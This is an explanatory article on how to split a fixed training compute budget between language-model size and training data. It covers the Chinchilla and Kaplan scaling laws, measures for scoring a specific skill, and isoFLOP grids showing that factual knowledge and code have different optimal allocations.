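# Allocating a fixed training compute budget to maximise a specific capability

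## Dividing a training budget between model size and data

Compute allocation is the choice of how to split a fixed amount of arithmetic between training a larger language model and training on more text. A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Model size, written N, is the number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Training runs the model over D tokens of text and adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

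Increasing either the model size, N, or the amount of training data, D, requires more arithmetic. This is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single addition or multiplication, and the total for a run is its training budget, C. Developers usually know C beforehand because they can calculate it from how many chips they have and for how long. At the largest scale, they can rarely afford a second attempt, so they have to use smaller experiments to choose the split between N and D.

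Developers usually score the finished models in those experiments by validation loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token in text kept out of training. A lower loss is better. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2.17 corresponds to a typical (geometric mean) probability of about 11% for the correct token. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts this loss from N, D or C. It is generally a power law, so each tenfold increase in the input shrinks the reducible part of the loss by the same factor. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against treating such a law as a universal theorem rather than a local empirical model.

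### Six operations per parameter per token

Nearly all the arithmetic in a language model consists of multiplying by its parameters and adding up the results. Each parameter therefore accounts for about two operations per token, one multiplication and one addition, when the model makes a prediction (the forward pass). Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter. It costs about twice as much, because it has to carry the error back through every layer and also compute the correction for every parameter in that layer. Two plus four makes six, and so

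C = 6ND.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gave this derivation. It leaves out the computation for comparing tokens with one another, which is small when the model is wide relative to the length of text it reads at once. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) counted all the operations for six models between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters and got between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND, so the approximation is close.

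A budget thus fixes only the product of N and D. If C is 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, N × D must be 10²¹. Training a model of 1 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens uses exactly this budget, as does training one of 50 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens.

Plotting validation loss against parameter count N for models trained with the same compute budget gives a U-shaped isoFLOP curve. The smallest models are capacity-limited. They see plenty of text but have too few parameters to represent what is in it, so more text would help little. The largest models are data-limited because they see too little text to set their many parameters well. The bottom of the U is the compute-optimal model size for that budget.

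### The Chinchilla law and the 20-token rule

Hoffmann and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, put the two limits into one formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for having only N parameters, and the third is the penalty for having only D tokens. The originally published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) later found faults in that fit and re-estimated the constants as E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The corrected constants give the following results for the budget of 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs.

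| Model size N | Training tokens D | Tokens per parameter | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 trillion | 1,000 | 0.357 | 0.085 | 2.259 |
| 2.5 billion | 400 billion | 160 | 0.260 | 0.119 | 2.196 |
| 7 billion | 143 billion | 20 | 0.182 | 0.173 | 2.172 |
| 20 billion | 50 billion | 2.5 | 0.126 | 0.254 | 2.198 |
| 50 billion | 20 billion | 0.4 | 0.092 | 0.356 | 2.265 |

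The optimum is near 7 billion parameters, and somewhat smaller or larger models do almost as well. The bottom row is probably too optimistic, because five of the original runs, all with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, did far worse than the formula predicts. Besiroglu and colleagues left those runs out of their main fit.

To locate such valleys, Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They used three methods. The first took the lowest loss any training curve reached at each level of compute. The second traced isoFLOP curves at nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs, fitted a parabola to each, and fitted a power law to the lowest points. The third fitted the formula above to all the runs at once. All three methods implied that N and D should grow in roughly equal proportion, so with ten times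 the compute, both the model and the amount of training text should be about 3.2 times larger.

The ratio D/N then stays nearly constant, and they estimate it at about 20. A model with 1 billion parameters needs about 20 billion tokens, and one with 1 trillion needs about 21 trillion. Substituting D = 20N into C = 6ND gives C = 120N², so the best model size is the square root of C/120.

### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

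The prevailing advice had favoured model size over data. Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, had concluded in 2020 that the best N grows as C^0.73 and the best D only as C^0.27. By this rule, ten times the budget should go into a model more than five times larger, trained on less than twice the text. Developers followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, each trained on about 300 billion tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens, about half a token per parameter.

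Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule at Gopher's budget, which they put at 5.76 × 10²³ FLOPs. The square-root formula gives 69 billion parameters for that budget. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens. (By C = 6ND, Chinchilla used about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOPs and Gopher 5.0 × 10²³, so the match is approximate.) Chinchilla had lower loss than Gopher on every section of the Pile, a large collection of varied text. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%.

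*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) attributes the disagreement between Kaplan's and Hoffmann's groups to how operations were counted, the length of the warm-up and the tuning of the optimizer. Its experiments began by closely reproducing Kaplan's raw exponent for N, which was 0.88 before an adjustment for batch size brought it to 0.73. Counting the operations in the model's last layer lowered the reproduced exponent to 0.70. Correcting the warm-up at the start of training, which was too long for small models, lowered it to 0.60, and tuning the optimizer lowered it to 0.52, close to Hoffmann's value. Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed the learning-rate schedule, the plan by which the size of the parameter adjustments shrinks over a run. Kaplan's group had used one long schedule for every model, which makes short runs look worse than they need to.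 But the 0.52 came from runs with no learning-rate decay, so the schedule cannot be the main explanation.

### What remains of the rule

Two reanalyses support the ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues noticed that the formula first published by Hoffmann's group implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, which conflicted with the group's other two methods and with Chinchilla itself. The fitting code had averaged errors instead of summing them, and the optimizer had stopped too early. Their refit gives about 20. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts reported by Hoffmann's group can be read in three ways, which differ by up to 15.2%, and that the ratio stays near 20 under each of them.

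But both checks reuse the 2022 runs, and new runs on other data give less consistent results. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025), an isoFLOP study of Transformers and a rival architecture, the best ratio falls as models grow. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) fitted two large grids of runs and found that the ratio fell with compute on one and rose on the other. One order of magnitude beyond the first grid's data, their recommended ratio differs from the Chinchilla law's by a factor of about ten.

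They trace part of the trouble to the form of the law, which adds a size penalty to a data penalty with no interaction term. The benefit of extra parameters is therefore the same however many tokens the model trains on. In their grids, raising N and D together lowered the loss by more than the sum of the separate gains. Raising the sum of the two penalties to a fitted power cut the error on the largest held-out runs of their own grid from 5.2% to 0.7%, but made little difference on the original Chinchilla data. It seems safest to treat 20 tokens per parameter as a measurement of one developer's text and training recipe, and to expect other developers to have to measure the ratio again. The isoFLOP method remains the common way to do so. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists Meta, DeepSeek and Microsoft among its users, but also shows that the method's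 parabolas can misplace the optimum.

Most developers now deliberately train models on far more data than the rule recommends for their size, which is called overtraining. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) explains that they do this to reduce the compute needed to use the model after training. A finished model takes about two operations per parameter to process each token. In the table above, the model with 2.5 billion parameters has a loss 0.024 higher than the one with 7 billion, but takes about a third as much compute to run.

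The departures are large. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) covers 257 models whose developers disclosed both parameter and training token counts. The median was about 6,800 tokens per parameter for models below 1 billion parameters, 1,040 between 1 and 10 billion, and 210 between 10 and 100 billion. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, it was 1,640 per active parameter. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (August 2025) estimates that the ratio among freely downloadable models had grown 3.1 times a year since 2022.

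Czech and colleagues note that developers still often train the largest model in a family near the optimum, and give the training budget of Meta's Llama 3 405B as 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. That works out to about 39 tokens per parameter, using C = 6ND. Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter* table lists Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B at 26.

### One capability instead of the average

Validation loss gives every token of the held-out text the same weight, so a token of punctuation or boilerplate counts as much as one in the line that completes a proof. A skill is a capability measured by a stated dataset and metric, such as the share of a set of mathematics problems that a model solves. It depends much more on some kinds of token than on others.

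This difference in weighting does not by itself move the optimum. If validation loss fully determined a skill, with lower loss always meaning better performance, the allocation with the lowest loss would also be the best one for the skill. Kaplan and colleagues found something close to this for other kinds of text, where loss on books or Wikipedia improved in step with loss on the training distribution and differed from it by a roughly constant amount. The optimum moves only if the benefit of adding parameters, relative to adding tokens, is different for the skill than for the loss.

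The best split for a skill could be far from the split that minimises loss. Suppose, for illustration, that a skill followed the corrected Chinchilla law but with twice the size penalty. At 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, the best choice would shift from 7 billion parameters and 143 billion tokens (20 tokens per parameter) to about 18 billion parameters and 54 billion tokens (3 tokens per parameter). A skill is parameter-heavy if its optimum has more parameters than the loss optimum at the same budget, and token-heavy if its optimum has more tokens.

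The Chinchilla results offer weak evidence that the best split between parameters and data depends on the skill. Chinchilla beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects but did worse on college mathematics, econometrics, moral scenarios and formal logic. It also lost on four of 62 BIG-bench tasks, including mathematical induction and logical arguments. Perhaps formal reasoning gained more from Gopher's extra parameters than from Chinchilla's extra text. But this is a single pair of models, with different optimizers and tokenizers, and some of those subjects have only about a hundred questions. Hoffmann and colleagues also repeated their isoFLOP analysis on computer code, where the best N grew as C^0.53, compared with C^0.50 for a set of web text. This is at most a slight lean towards parameters. Establishing whether a skill has its own optimum requires a grid of training runs scored on that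 skill.

A developer with a fixed budget and one target capability needs to know which configuration maximises that capability. A formula that overstates every candidate's skill by the same amount still leads to the same choice. A forecaster, say at a government institute, needs to know how strong the capability could become if somebody spent a given budget on it. Assuming the loss-optimal split would understate this for any skill with a different optimum. The forecaster also relies more on extrapolation, and Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) found in *Ambiguous Fits* that scaling laws fitting the same runs equally well can differ by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute they imply for one target loss.

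## Choosing a measure of the capability and a fit that can rank allocations

To find the best split for a skill, a developer has to score trained models on a dataset that quantifies the skill. In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) count a dataset as quantifying a skill if a model's performance on it, by a stated metric, correlates with the model's ability to perform the skill. The compute optimum for the skill is then the pair (N, D) that gives the best value of that metric at a fixed budget.

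Several datasets can measure the same skill. Roberts and colleagues use TriviaQA, Natural Questions, SQuAD and parts of MMLU for factual knowledge, so they can check whether a pattern in one dataset also appears in the others. A single dataset can also test more than one skill. For example, a mathematics word problem tests reading as well as arithmetic, so people can reasonably disagree about which skill to label a dataset with.

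### Four candidate measures

**Answer loss** is the average negative log probability that a model assigns to the reference answer, given the question. It is validation loss computed only on the text that matters for the skill, and it starts to fall long before the model can answer any questions correctly. If the probability of the correct answer rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, the model still gets the question wrong almost every time, but its loss falls from 13.8 to 6.9. When accuracy is near its maximum, answer loss still distinguishes a model that assigns 99% probability to the right answer from one that assigns 90%. Roberts and colleagues use it for all their skill results.

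Its weakness is that it scores one particular wording, which the model might never produce itself. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) ranked seven weak models by their loss on worked solutions and compared this ranking with the one by true accuracy. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.33 on AIME, a mathematics competition, and −0.05 on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The test was severe because the models' accuracies differed by less than 1.5 percentage points on either benchmark.

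**Accuracy** is the share of questions a model gets right and is usually what the developer cares about, but it carries little information in small models. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested Delphi, a series of models trained with the same recipe at increasing compute budgets, on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. Every model below 10²² FLOPs scored between 0.5% and 2%. On a test of 1,000 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 1% will typically score between 0.4% and 1.6% by chance, so an isoFLOP curve at that level would show mostly noise.

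On multiple-choice tests the floor is the guessing rate. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, rescale accuracy Q to

Q′ = (Q − Q_random) / (1 − Q_random),

so that with a guessing rate of 25%, a score of 40% becomes 20%. This moves the floor to zero but adds no information about models sitting on it. When fitting accuracy against compute, they dropped runs less than five points above chance.

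Benchmark scores also have a ceiling below 100%, because some questions are ambiguous or have wrong answer keys. Krajewski and colleagues estimated the highest achievable score at about 90% for PIQA and 91% for HellaSwag, two tests of common sense. The same method gave 51% for WebQS, a set of factual questions. They think this estimate is probably wrong because none of their models scored near the ceiling, and a developer can only locate a ceiling with models that score close to it.

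Van Adrichem and colleagues raise weak models' near-zero scores by giving them part of the solution. They show the model the beginning of a worked solution or the whole solution with some words masked, or they mix in a stronger model's predictions. With half the words visible, every Delphi model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs scored above 7% on GSM8K. The hints roughly preserved the order of the models. But finishing a half-solved problem is a slightly different skill from solving it from scratch, and the experiments do not test whether the two skills have the same compute optimum.

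**Success in k attempts**, or pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k sampled answers is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − q)^k. A 1% chance per attempt becomes 63% over 100 attempts, so weak models can score measurably above zero, but generating the answers takes 100 times as much compute. Strong models also approach 100% sooner. The measure makes little sense for multiple-choice questions, because repeated guessing will find the answer.

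Pass@k can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a test has two problems. Model A solves one 40% of the time and never solves the other, while model B solves each 15% of the time. A's accuracy is 20% and B's is 15%. But if a problem counts as solved when any of ten attempts succeeds, A scores about 50% and B about 80%. Something similar happened among the seven weak models on Humanity's Last Exam, where agreement between the pass@k ranking and the accuracy ranking fell from 0.62 at k = 5 to 0.05 at k = 50. On AIME the two rankings were the same up to k = 50.

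**A latent skill** is an ability score that researchers infer statistically from the correlated results of many benchmarks. *Sloth* (Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024) models each benchmark score as a rising function of a weighted sum of a few such skills. A skill score captures what the benchmarks have in common, so the noise of any single test matters less. A benchmark on which most models are at chance or at the ceiling contributes almost nothing. The main difficulty is naming the skills, because different rotations of them fit the benchmark scores equally well. A skill labelled "reasoning" therefore partly reflects the rotation the researcher chose, and another rotation could have a different compute optimum.

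Training adds noise to all four measures. Van Adrichem and colleagues forecast Delphi's GSM8K scores with an average error of 10.2 points when they used one run per budget, and 3.3 points when they averaged runs with different random seeds. Small models are also harder to tune. When Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried random training settings in *Small-Scale Experiments*, 7.9% of the settings came close to the best loss for a model with 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% for one with 134 million. Too little tuning will therefore make small models look worse than they are and push the apparent optimum towards more parameters.

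### A rising curve leaves the optimum where it was

Many forecasts predict some other quantity and convert it into a score, rather than fitting the skill directly. A short argument is enough to determine whether such a forecast can be used to choose an allocation.

Let q(N, D) be any quantity and g a strictly increasing function, and suppose (N\*, D\*) gives the largest q of all pairs with 6ND = C. Because g is increasing, g(q(N, D)) ≤ g(q(N\*, D\*)) for every such pair, so (N\*, D\*) also maximises g(q). A pair with a smaller q has a smaller g(q), so it cannot maximise g(q). If g never decreases but is flat in places, as an accuracy curve is at chance, several pairs may tie, but (N\*, D\*) still maximises g(q). The same argument applies to a loss L, which should be low, with q = −L.

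Now take the usual two-step forecast, which Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, write out. Its first step is the Chinchilla formula for validation loss. Its second step converts the loss to accuracy with an S-shaped curve,

Accuracy = d + a / (1 + exp(−b(L₀ − L))),

where d is the floor, a the height of the climb, b its steepness and L₀ the loss at the midpoint. With a and b positive, accuracy rises whenever loss falls, so the forecast always returns the loss optimum.

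The five models in the earlier table, all with a budget of 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, show this. With illustrative values of d = 0, a = 1, b = 10 and L₀ = 2.2, the predicted accuracies from the smallest model to the largest are 36%, 51%, 57%, 50% and 34%. Other constants would change the percentages, but the model with 7 billion parameters would still have the highest predicted accuracy. A developer could fit separate curves for mathematics and factual recall and get quite different forecasts, but the same model would rank first in both.

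A two-step forecast gives a skill-specific allocation only if its first step predicts loss on the skill's own data, called answer loss here. The Chinchilla constants A, B, α and β then describe how answer loss depends on parameters N and training tokens D, and the optimal allocation can differ from the one for general text. The second step, which converts answer loss to accuracy, does not change the optimum as long as accuracy rises when answer loss falls. Under that condition, a developer who only wants the allocation can skip the conversion, but anyone forecasting accuracy still needs it.

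The models in *Semiprime Factorization with Discrete Diffusion and Beam Search* (2026) learn only to factor numbers, so their validation loss is the loss on that skill. The isoFLOP curves for loss and accuracy both have their best point near 300 million parameters. At the same budgets, models of about 10 billion parameters saw too little data and did little better than a baseline that cannot factor.

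On a single problem, pass@k increases with q, so the same allocation maximises both. This argument does not extend to benchmark averages, because average pass@k is not a function of average accuracy, as in the example of models A and B. Different allocations can therefore maximise the two averages.

### Whether validation loss is enough

Lourie and colleagues assume in their experiments that validation loss determines skills, which they call the perplexity-capability correspondence. If so, the allocation that minimises loss would also be best for every skill. They rely on a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with the same loss on the same training data have the same capabilities, even if they differ in size, architecture or tokenizer.

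However, an approximate correspondence between loss and accuracy would not show that the same allocation is best for both, because loss changes so little near its optimum. Suppose each doubling of model size N helped a skill as much as a 0.022 reduction in loss would, in addition to its effect through validation loss. Under the corrected Chinchilla law at 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, the best model size for that skill would double from 7 billion to 14 billion parameters. Increasing the budget tenfold lowers loss by about 0.12, so this bonus would be easy to miss in a plot of accuracy against loss for models with very different budgets.

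A high correlation between loss and accuracy is weak evidence that loss can rank allocations. Krajewski and colleagues report that nearly every loss they tried explained more than 95% of the variance in benchmark accuracy. But almost every measure improves with compute, so models with a wide range of budgets will show a strong correlation in any case. A better test compares models with the same budget but different splits between parameters and training tokens. Roberts and colleagues did this with the data mix held fixed, and found that factual knowledge favoured more parameters, while code favoured more training tokens. This difference could not arise if loss corresponded exactly to accuracy.

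### Laws that use only total compute

Some laws skip the loss and predict benchmark scores from the training budget. Maia Polo and colleagues describe two from 2024, one by Owen and one by Ruan and colleagues, that share the form

score = γ + (1 − γ) σ(a + b log C),

where γ is the score from guessing and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Since C = 6ND, every split of a budget has the same C and therefore the same predicted score. The models with 1 billion and 50 billion parameters in the earlier table would tie with the one in between that has the lowest loss. Such a law may still be good for forecasting what developers will achieve if they keep splitting their budgets as they do now. It cannot choose a split.

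The same limit applies to newer, more accurate laws, because a fit needs N and D as separate inputs to rank allocations. Krajewski and colleagues' main formula, −log Q = A/C^α, uses only compute, and they fitted it to models that all had 20 tokens per parameter. Van Adrichem and colleagues predict accuracy from the amount of hinting and either compute, for Delphi, or parameter count, for other model families. A law in parameter count alone is no better for ranking allocations because it always favours the largest model.

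### How reliably benchmark scores follow a fit

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as validation loss fell. On the other 28, performance got worse, changed direction, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or was too noisy to judge.

A sudden jump in performance ruins a forecast but doesn't change the best allocation, because performance still rises as loss falls. If performance gets worse as loss falls, the allocation that minimises loss is the worst choice at that budget. Some of the irregularity came from the experiments themselves. Performance on CommonsenseQA changed direction in one set of models but improved steadily in another, where the test offered a different number of answer choices. Performance on BoolQ showed no trend across models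 with similar losses, but did across a wider range of losses.

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to predict accuracy from average validation loss for each of 66 tasks. Even with the true loss at the later checkpoint, the curves were off by 3.56 percentage points on average. A neural network given the loss on each token, plus the task scores from the first fifth of the run, was off by 1.99 points. Much of the improvement seems to come from those early scores, since a version of the network given no losses beat one given average losses on most of the benchmarks they list. The network extrapolates a run that has already started, so it cannot be used to choose N and D in advance.

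Direct fits of accuracy have done better than two-step forecasts in at least one large comparison. Krajewski and colleagues trained 130 models with up to 17.6 billion parameters on a mixture of web text, code and mathematics. They fitted each method to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs and predicted runs that used up to about six times as much compute. The direct power law was off by 1.5 points on average and the two-step methods by 4.4 and 4.7, although some of the two-step methods had fitted the smaller runs very closely. They probably did worse because errors in the predicted loss carry over into the predicted accuracy. The direct law was less accurate on some harder tasks, with an error of 5.6 points on GSM8K.

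Extrapolating from small models also fails when their scores are near zero. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, and it predicted almost 100% on AIME for a model that scored 12%. Across several model families and benchmarks, adding scores measured with hints to the fit cut the median forecasting error from 21 to 4.3 points.

All these errors concern how high the score will be. Evidence on whether direct fits find the right split is much thinner. Krajewski and colleagues also fitted a law with separate inputs,

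−log Q = A/N^α + B/D^β,

to models with 10 to 160 tokens per parameter. On held-out runs, which had either larger budgets or the highest ratio, it was off by 1.8 points on average. They do not use it to recommend allocations, but their published constants imply an optimum for each of their 12 benchmarks. For a budget of 10²¹ FLOPs, five of them are:

| Benchmark | Content | Best N | Best D | Tokens per parameter |
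|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQS | factual questions | 10.2 billion | 16 billion | 1.6 |
| TriviaQA | factual questions | 3.5 billion | 48 billion | 14 |
| HumanEval | programming | 4.5 billion | 37 billion | 8 |
| GSM8K | school mathematics | 3.2 billion | 52 billion | 16 |
| LBPP | programming | 2.6 billion | 63 billion | 24 |

The optimum varies between tests of the same skill, so these results don't establish a single optimum for each of the five skills. The optimal model size differs by a factor of three between the two sets of factual questions, and by a factor of 1.7 between the two programming tests. Seven of the 12 optima, including those for WebQS and HumanEval, have fewer than 10 tokens per parameter, a lower ratio than any model in the study. Accuracy, like loss, changes slowly around its optimum, so a fit can predict accuracy to within two points and still be a poor guide to the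 best split.

Roberts and colleagues had a related problem with answer loss. A single formula in N and D fitted their skill datasets poorly, which they attribute to noise and the datasets' small size. They instead fitted a separate parabola at each budget, which needs no assumption about how the budgets relate to each other.

### Choosing the measure

Answer loss on the skill's own data is the best default measure for choosing an allocation. It requires a reference answer, and the developer should check that lower answer loss goes with higher accuracy among models trained with the same compute budget.

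If that check fails, or if there is no single correct answer to score, accuracy is better. The models should score at least five points above chance and clearly below the ceiling, and the test needs enough questions that the differences between splits exceed the sampling error. Pass@k makes sense if people will use the finished model with k attempts and can tell which attempt succeeded. A latent skill is mainly useful to developers who cannot afford their own training runs and have to rely on published scores.

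## Finding the best allocation with a purpose-built grid of training runs

The most direct way to find the best split for a skill is to repeat the isoFLOP experiment behind the Chinchilla rule and score the models on the skill as well as on general text. Scoring the skill requires no extra training runs, so a developer who kept the models from an earlier isoFLOP study only has to evaluate them on the skill.

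### From training runs to an allocation rule

The developer chooses several training budgets, each larger than the last by the same factor. At each budget C they train models of several sizes N, each on D = C/(6N) tokens. They score every finished model on the skill and plot the scores for each budget against the logarithm of N.

Because the scores are noisy and the sizes are some way apart, the best model at a budget is rarely at exactly the best size. The usual remedy is to fit a parabola,

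answer loss = c₀ + c₁ log N + c₂ (log N)²,

which is lowest at log N = −c₁/(2c₂) if c₂ is positive. For accuracy, the parabola opens downwards and the developer looks for its highest point.

Suppose the budget is 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, so N × D is 10¹⁸, and models with 200, 400 and 800 million parameters have answer losses of 1.30, 1.26 and 1.28. Plotted against the logarithm of model size, the parabola through these points is lowest at about 450 million parameters. Dividing 10¹⁸ by that size gives 2.2 billion tokens, or 5 tokens per parameter.

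The last step is to fit a power law, N = G × C^a, to the best model sizes across all the budgets. The best D then grows as C^(1−a), because the product of N and D must grow in proportion to C. If the best size in the example rose to 4 billion parameters at 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, a would be 0.475, and the power law would give about 36 billion parameters at 6 × 10²² FLOPs. Tokens per parameter rise with the budget when a is below 0.5 and fall when it is above 0.5.

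Meta used a grid of this kind, scored on validation loss, to choose the size of its largest Llama 3 model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes training runs with budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOPs and models from 40 million to 16 billion parameters. In every run the learning rate rose for 2,000 steps and then fell to a tenth of its peak, and all models at one budget used the same batch size. Extrapolated to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, the fitted trend gave an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, and Meta built a model with 405 billion parameters.

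A grid takes little compute compared with a run of that size. Nine budgets spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs, with ten models at each, would use about 5.5 × 10²² FLOPs, or 0.15% of what Llama 3 405B used. The percentage is much higher for a developer whose final model is only ten times larger than the largest model in the grid.

Some of the parabolas will be unusable. *Know, then Draw* (2026), a paper on image-generating models, accepts a parabola only if it is fitted to at least three model sizes, bends upwards, and has both its lowest point and the best observed model strictly inside the range of sizes. Only eight of the paper's 15 budgets passed. The estimate of the exponent a also depended heavily on the fitting method. It was 0.45 from the accepted parabolas, 0.55 from the lower envelope of the training curves, and 0.70 from a single parametric formula.

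The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats advice to fit the Chinchilla formula directly, because fitting parabolas can misplace the optimum. This advice is harder to follow for skills, since Roberts and colleagues found that a formula of this type fitted their skill datasets poorly.

### Factual knowledge and code on the same grid

Roberts and colleagues ran the most thorough test of whether different skills have different best allocations. They roughly followed the Llama 3 recipe, training models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs. About 58% of the training documents were rich in factual knowledge, 20% contained code, and 22% fitted neither category.

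They scored the models by answer loss on 19 datasets, nine for knowledge and ten for code. To make the knowledge datasets test only memorised facts, they removed the passages that normally accompany SQuAD's questions and dropped the MMLU subjects that test reasoning or were hard to classify. The code datasets included HumanEval, where the model writes short functions, and RepoBench, where it completes code within a larger project.

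They looked for patterns in a hypothesis split of nine datasets, then checked them on a held-out split of ten. In both splits, the best allocation was more parameter-heavy than the loss optimum for every knowledge dataset and more token-heavy for every code dataset. For knowledge, the difference was largest at the smaller budgets.

The averages exclude one dataset, SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software issues. At the two smallest budgets, it favoured more tokens so strongly that the parabola's optimum fell outside the range of model sizes trained. The other code datasets also favoured more tokens, but the optimum for SWE-bench is unknown.

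The 19 datasets agree impressively, but they are not independent tests. The results all come from the same trained models, so if one model size trained badly, the error would affect every dataset. Several datasets also have a close relative in the other split. TriviaQA appears in both, and the hypothesis split's MultiPL-E is a translation of the held-out split's HumanEval into other programming languages. The held-out split therefore guards well against picking convenient datasets, but poorly against quirks of the training recipe or text.

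There is also a problem with the baseline. Roberts and colleagues took the loss optimum from the Llama 3 trend instead of estimating it from their own models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* prints this trend as D = 0.29 × C^0.53, which gives about 10.5 trillion tokens at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, but the same paper reports 16.55 trillion. Matching that figure would require an exponent of about 0.538. Over the budgets in the skill grid, the printed exponent puts the best N 40% to 47% higher than an exponent of 0.538 does.

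If the baseline came from the printed constants, it probably has too many parameters. That would make code look more token-heavy than it is and knowledge look less parameter-heavy than it is. The comparison between knowledge and code is safer because it does not depend on the baseline.

### The share of relevant text moves the optimum

The training text contained almost three times as many knowledge documents as code documents, which could by itself explain why code needed more tokens. Only about 2 billion of every 10 billion tokens were code, so if a model needs a certain amount of code to learn to program, it must also be trained on a lot of other text.

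To test this, Roberts and colleagues made nine more mixtures. In five they varied the share of code from about 11% to more than 80%, and in the other four they varied the share of knowledge from 22% to 85%. They trained 16 models on each mixture, all at the smallest budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, and again found the optimum for each skill.

Adding more text relevant to a skill moved its optimum towards larger models. The pattern was clear for code and noisier for knowledge, perhaps because code is easy to identify while facts are scattered through all kinds of documents. So the composition of the training text explains part of the original difference.

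To estimate how large this effect could be, suppose that only code tokens helped with code, so that a share f of code turned D training tokens into fD useful ones. Replacing D with fD in the corrected Chinchilla formula makes the best N grow roughly as the square root of f. Raising the share from 11% to 82% would then make the best model about 2.8 times larger. Roberts and colleagues report that one skill's optimum varied by much less across their mixtures, almost 50%, probably because models also learn things useful for programming from text that is not code.

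The composition of the text does not fully explain the difference, however. When the researchers compared the two skills at equal shares of relevant text, such as 40% knowledge in one mixture and 40% code in another, the best model size was still larger for knowledge, and it rose faster as the share increased. They suspect this is because facts are harder to compress than code. The gap in best model size was wider for datasets that contain only Python than for those that cover several programming languages.

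In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained 117 models with 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters on 2 to 128 billion tokens, and found that code needed substantially more tokens per parameter than natural language. The result is about loss on code, not benchmark scores, but it comes from different models and text, so it gives the code finding some of the independent support it lacked. It may not hold for every kind of code. A later paper, *Scaling Laws for Code: Every Programming Language Matters* (2025), points out that the earlier study covered a single programming language.

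Adding code raises the best model size for code, and removing knowledge text lowers the best size for knowledge, so some mixture should give both skills the same best size. Roberts and colleagues found that the two sizes matched with about 2.1 times as much code as knowledge text on the hypothesis split, and 2.7 times as much on the held-out split. Their original mixture had about a third as much code as knowledge text. If the remaining 22% of documents stayed the same, reaching a ratio of 2.1 would mean raising code from 20% to 53% and cutting knowledge text from 58% to 25%.

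Such a mixture would remove the conflict over model size, but knowledge scores get worse as code displaces knowledge text. A developer would be choosing worse training text for one skill so that both skills have the same optimal model size. This conflict doesn't arise when there is only one target skill.

For that developer, the more useful finding is how much the mixture matters. At the smallest budget, adding code text improved code loss more than moving up to the next budget on the original mixture did. It makes sense to settle the mixture before running the grid, because a size chosen on one mixture may be wrong for another.

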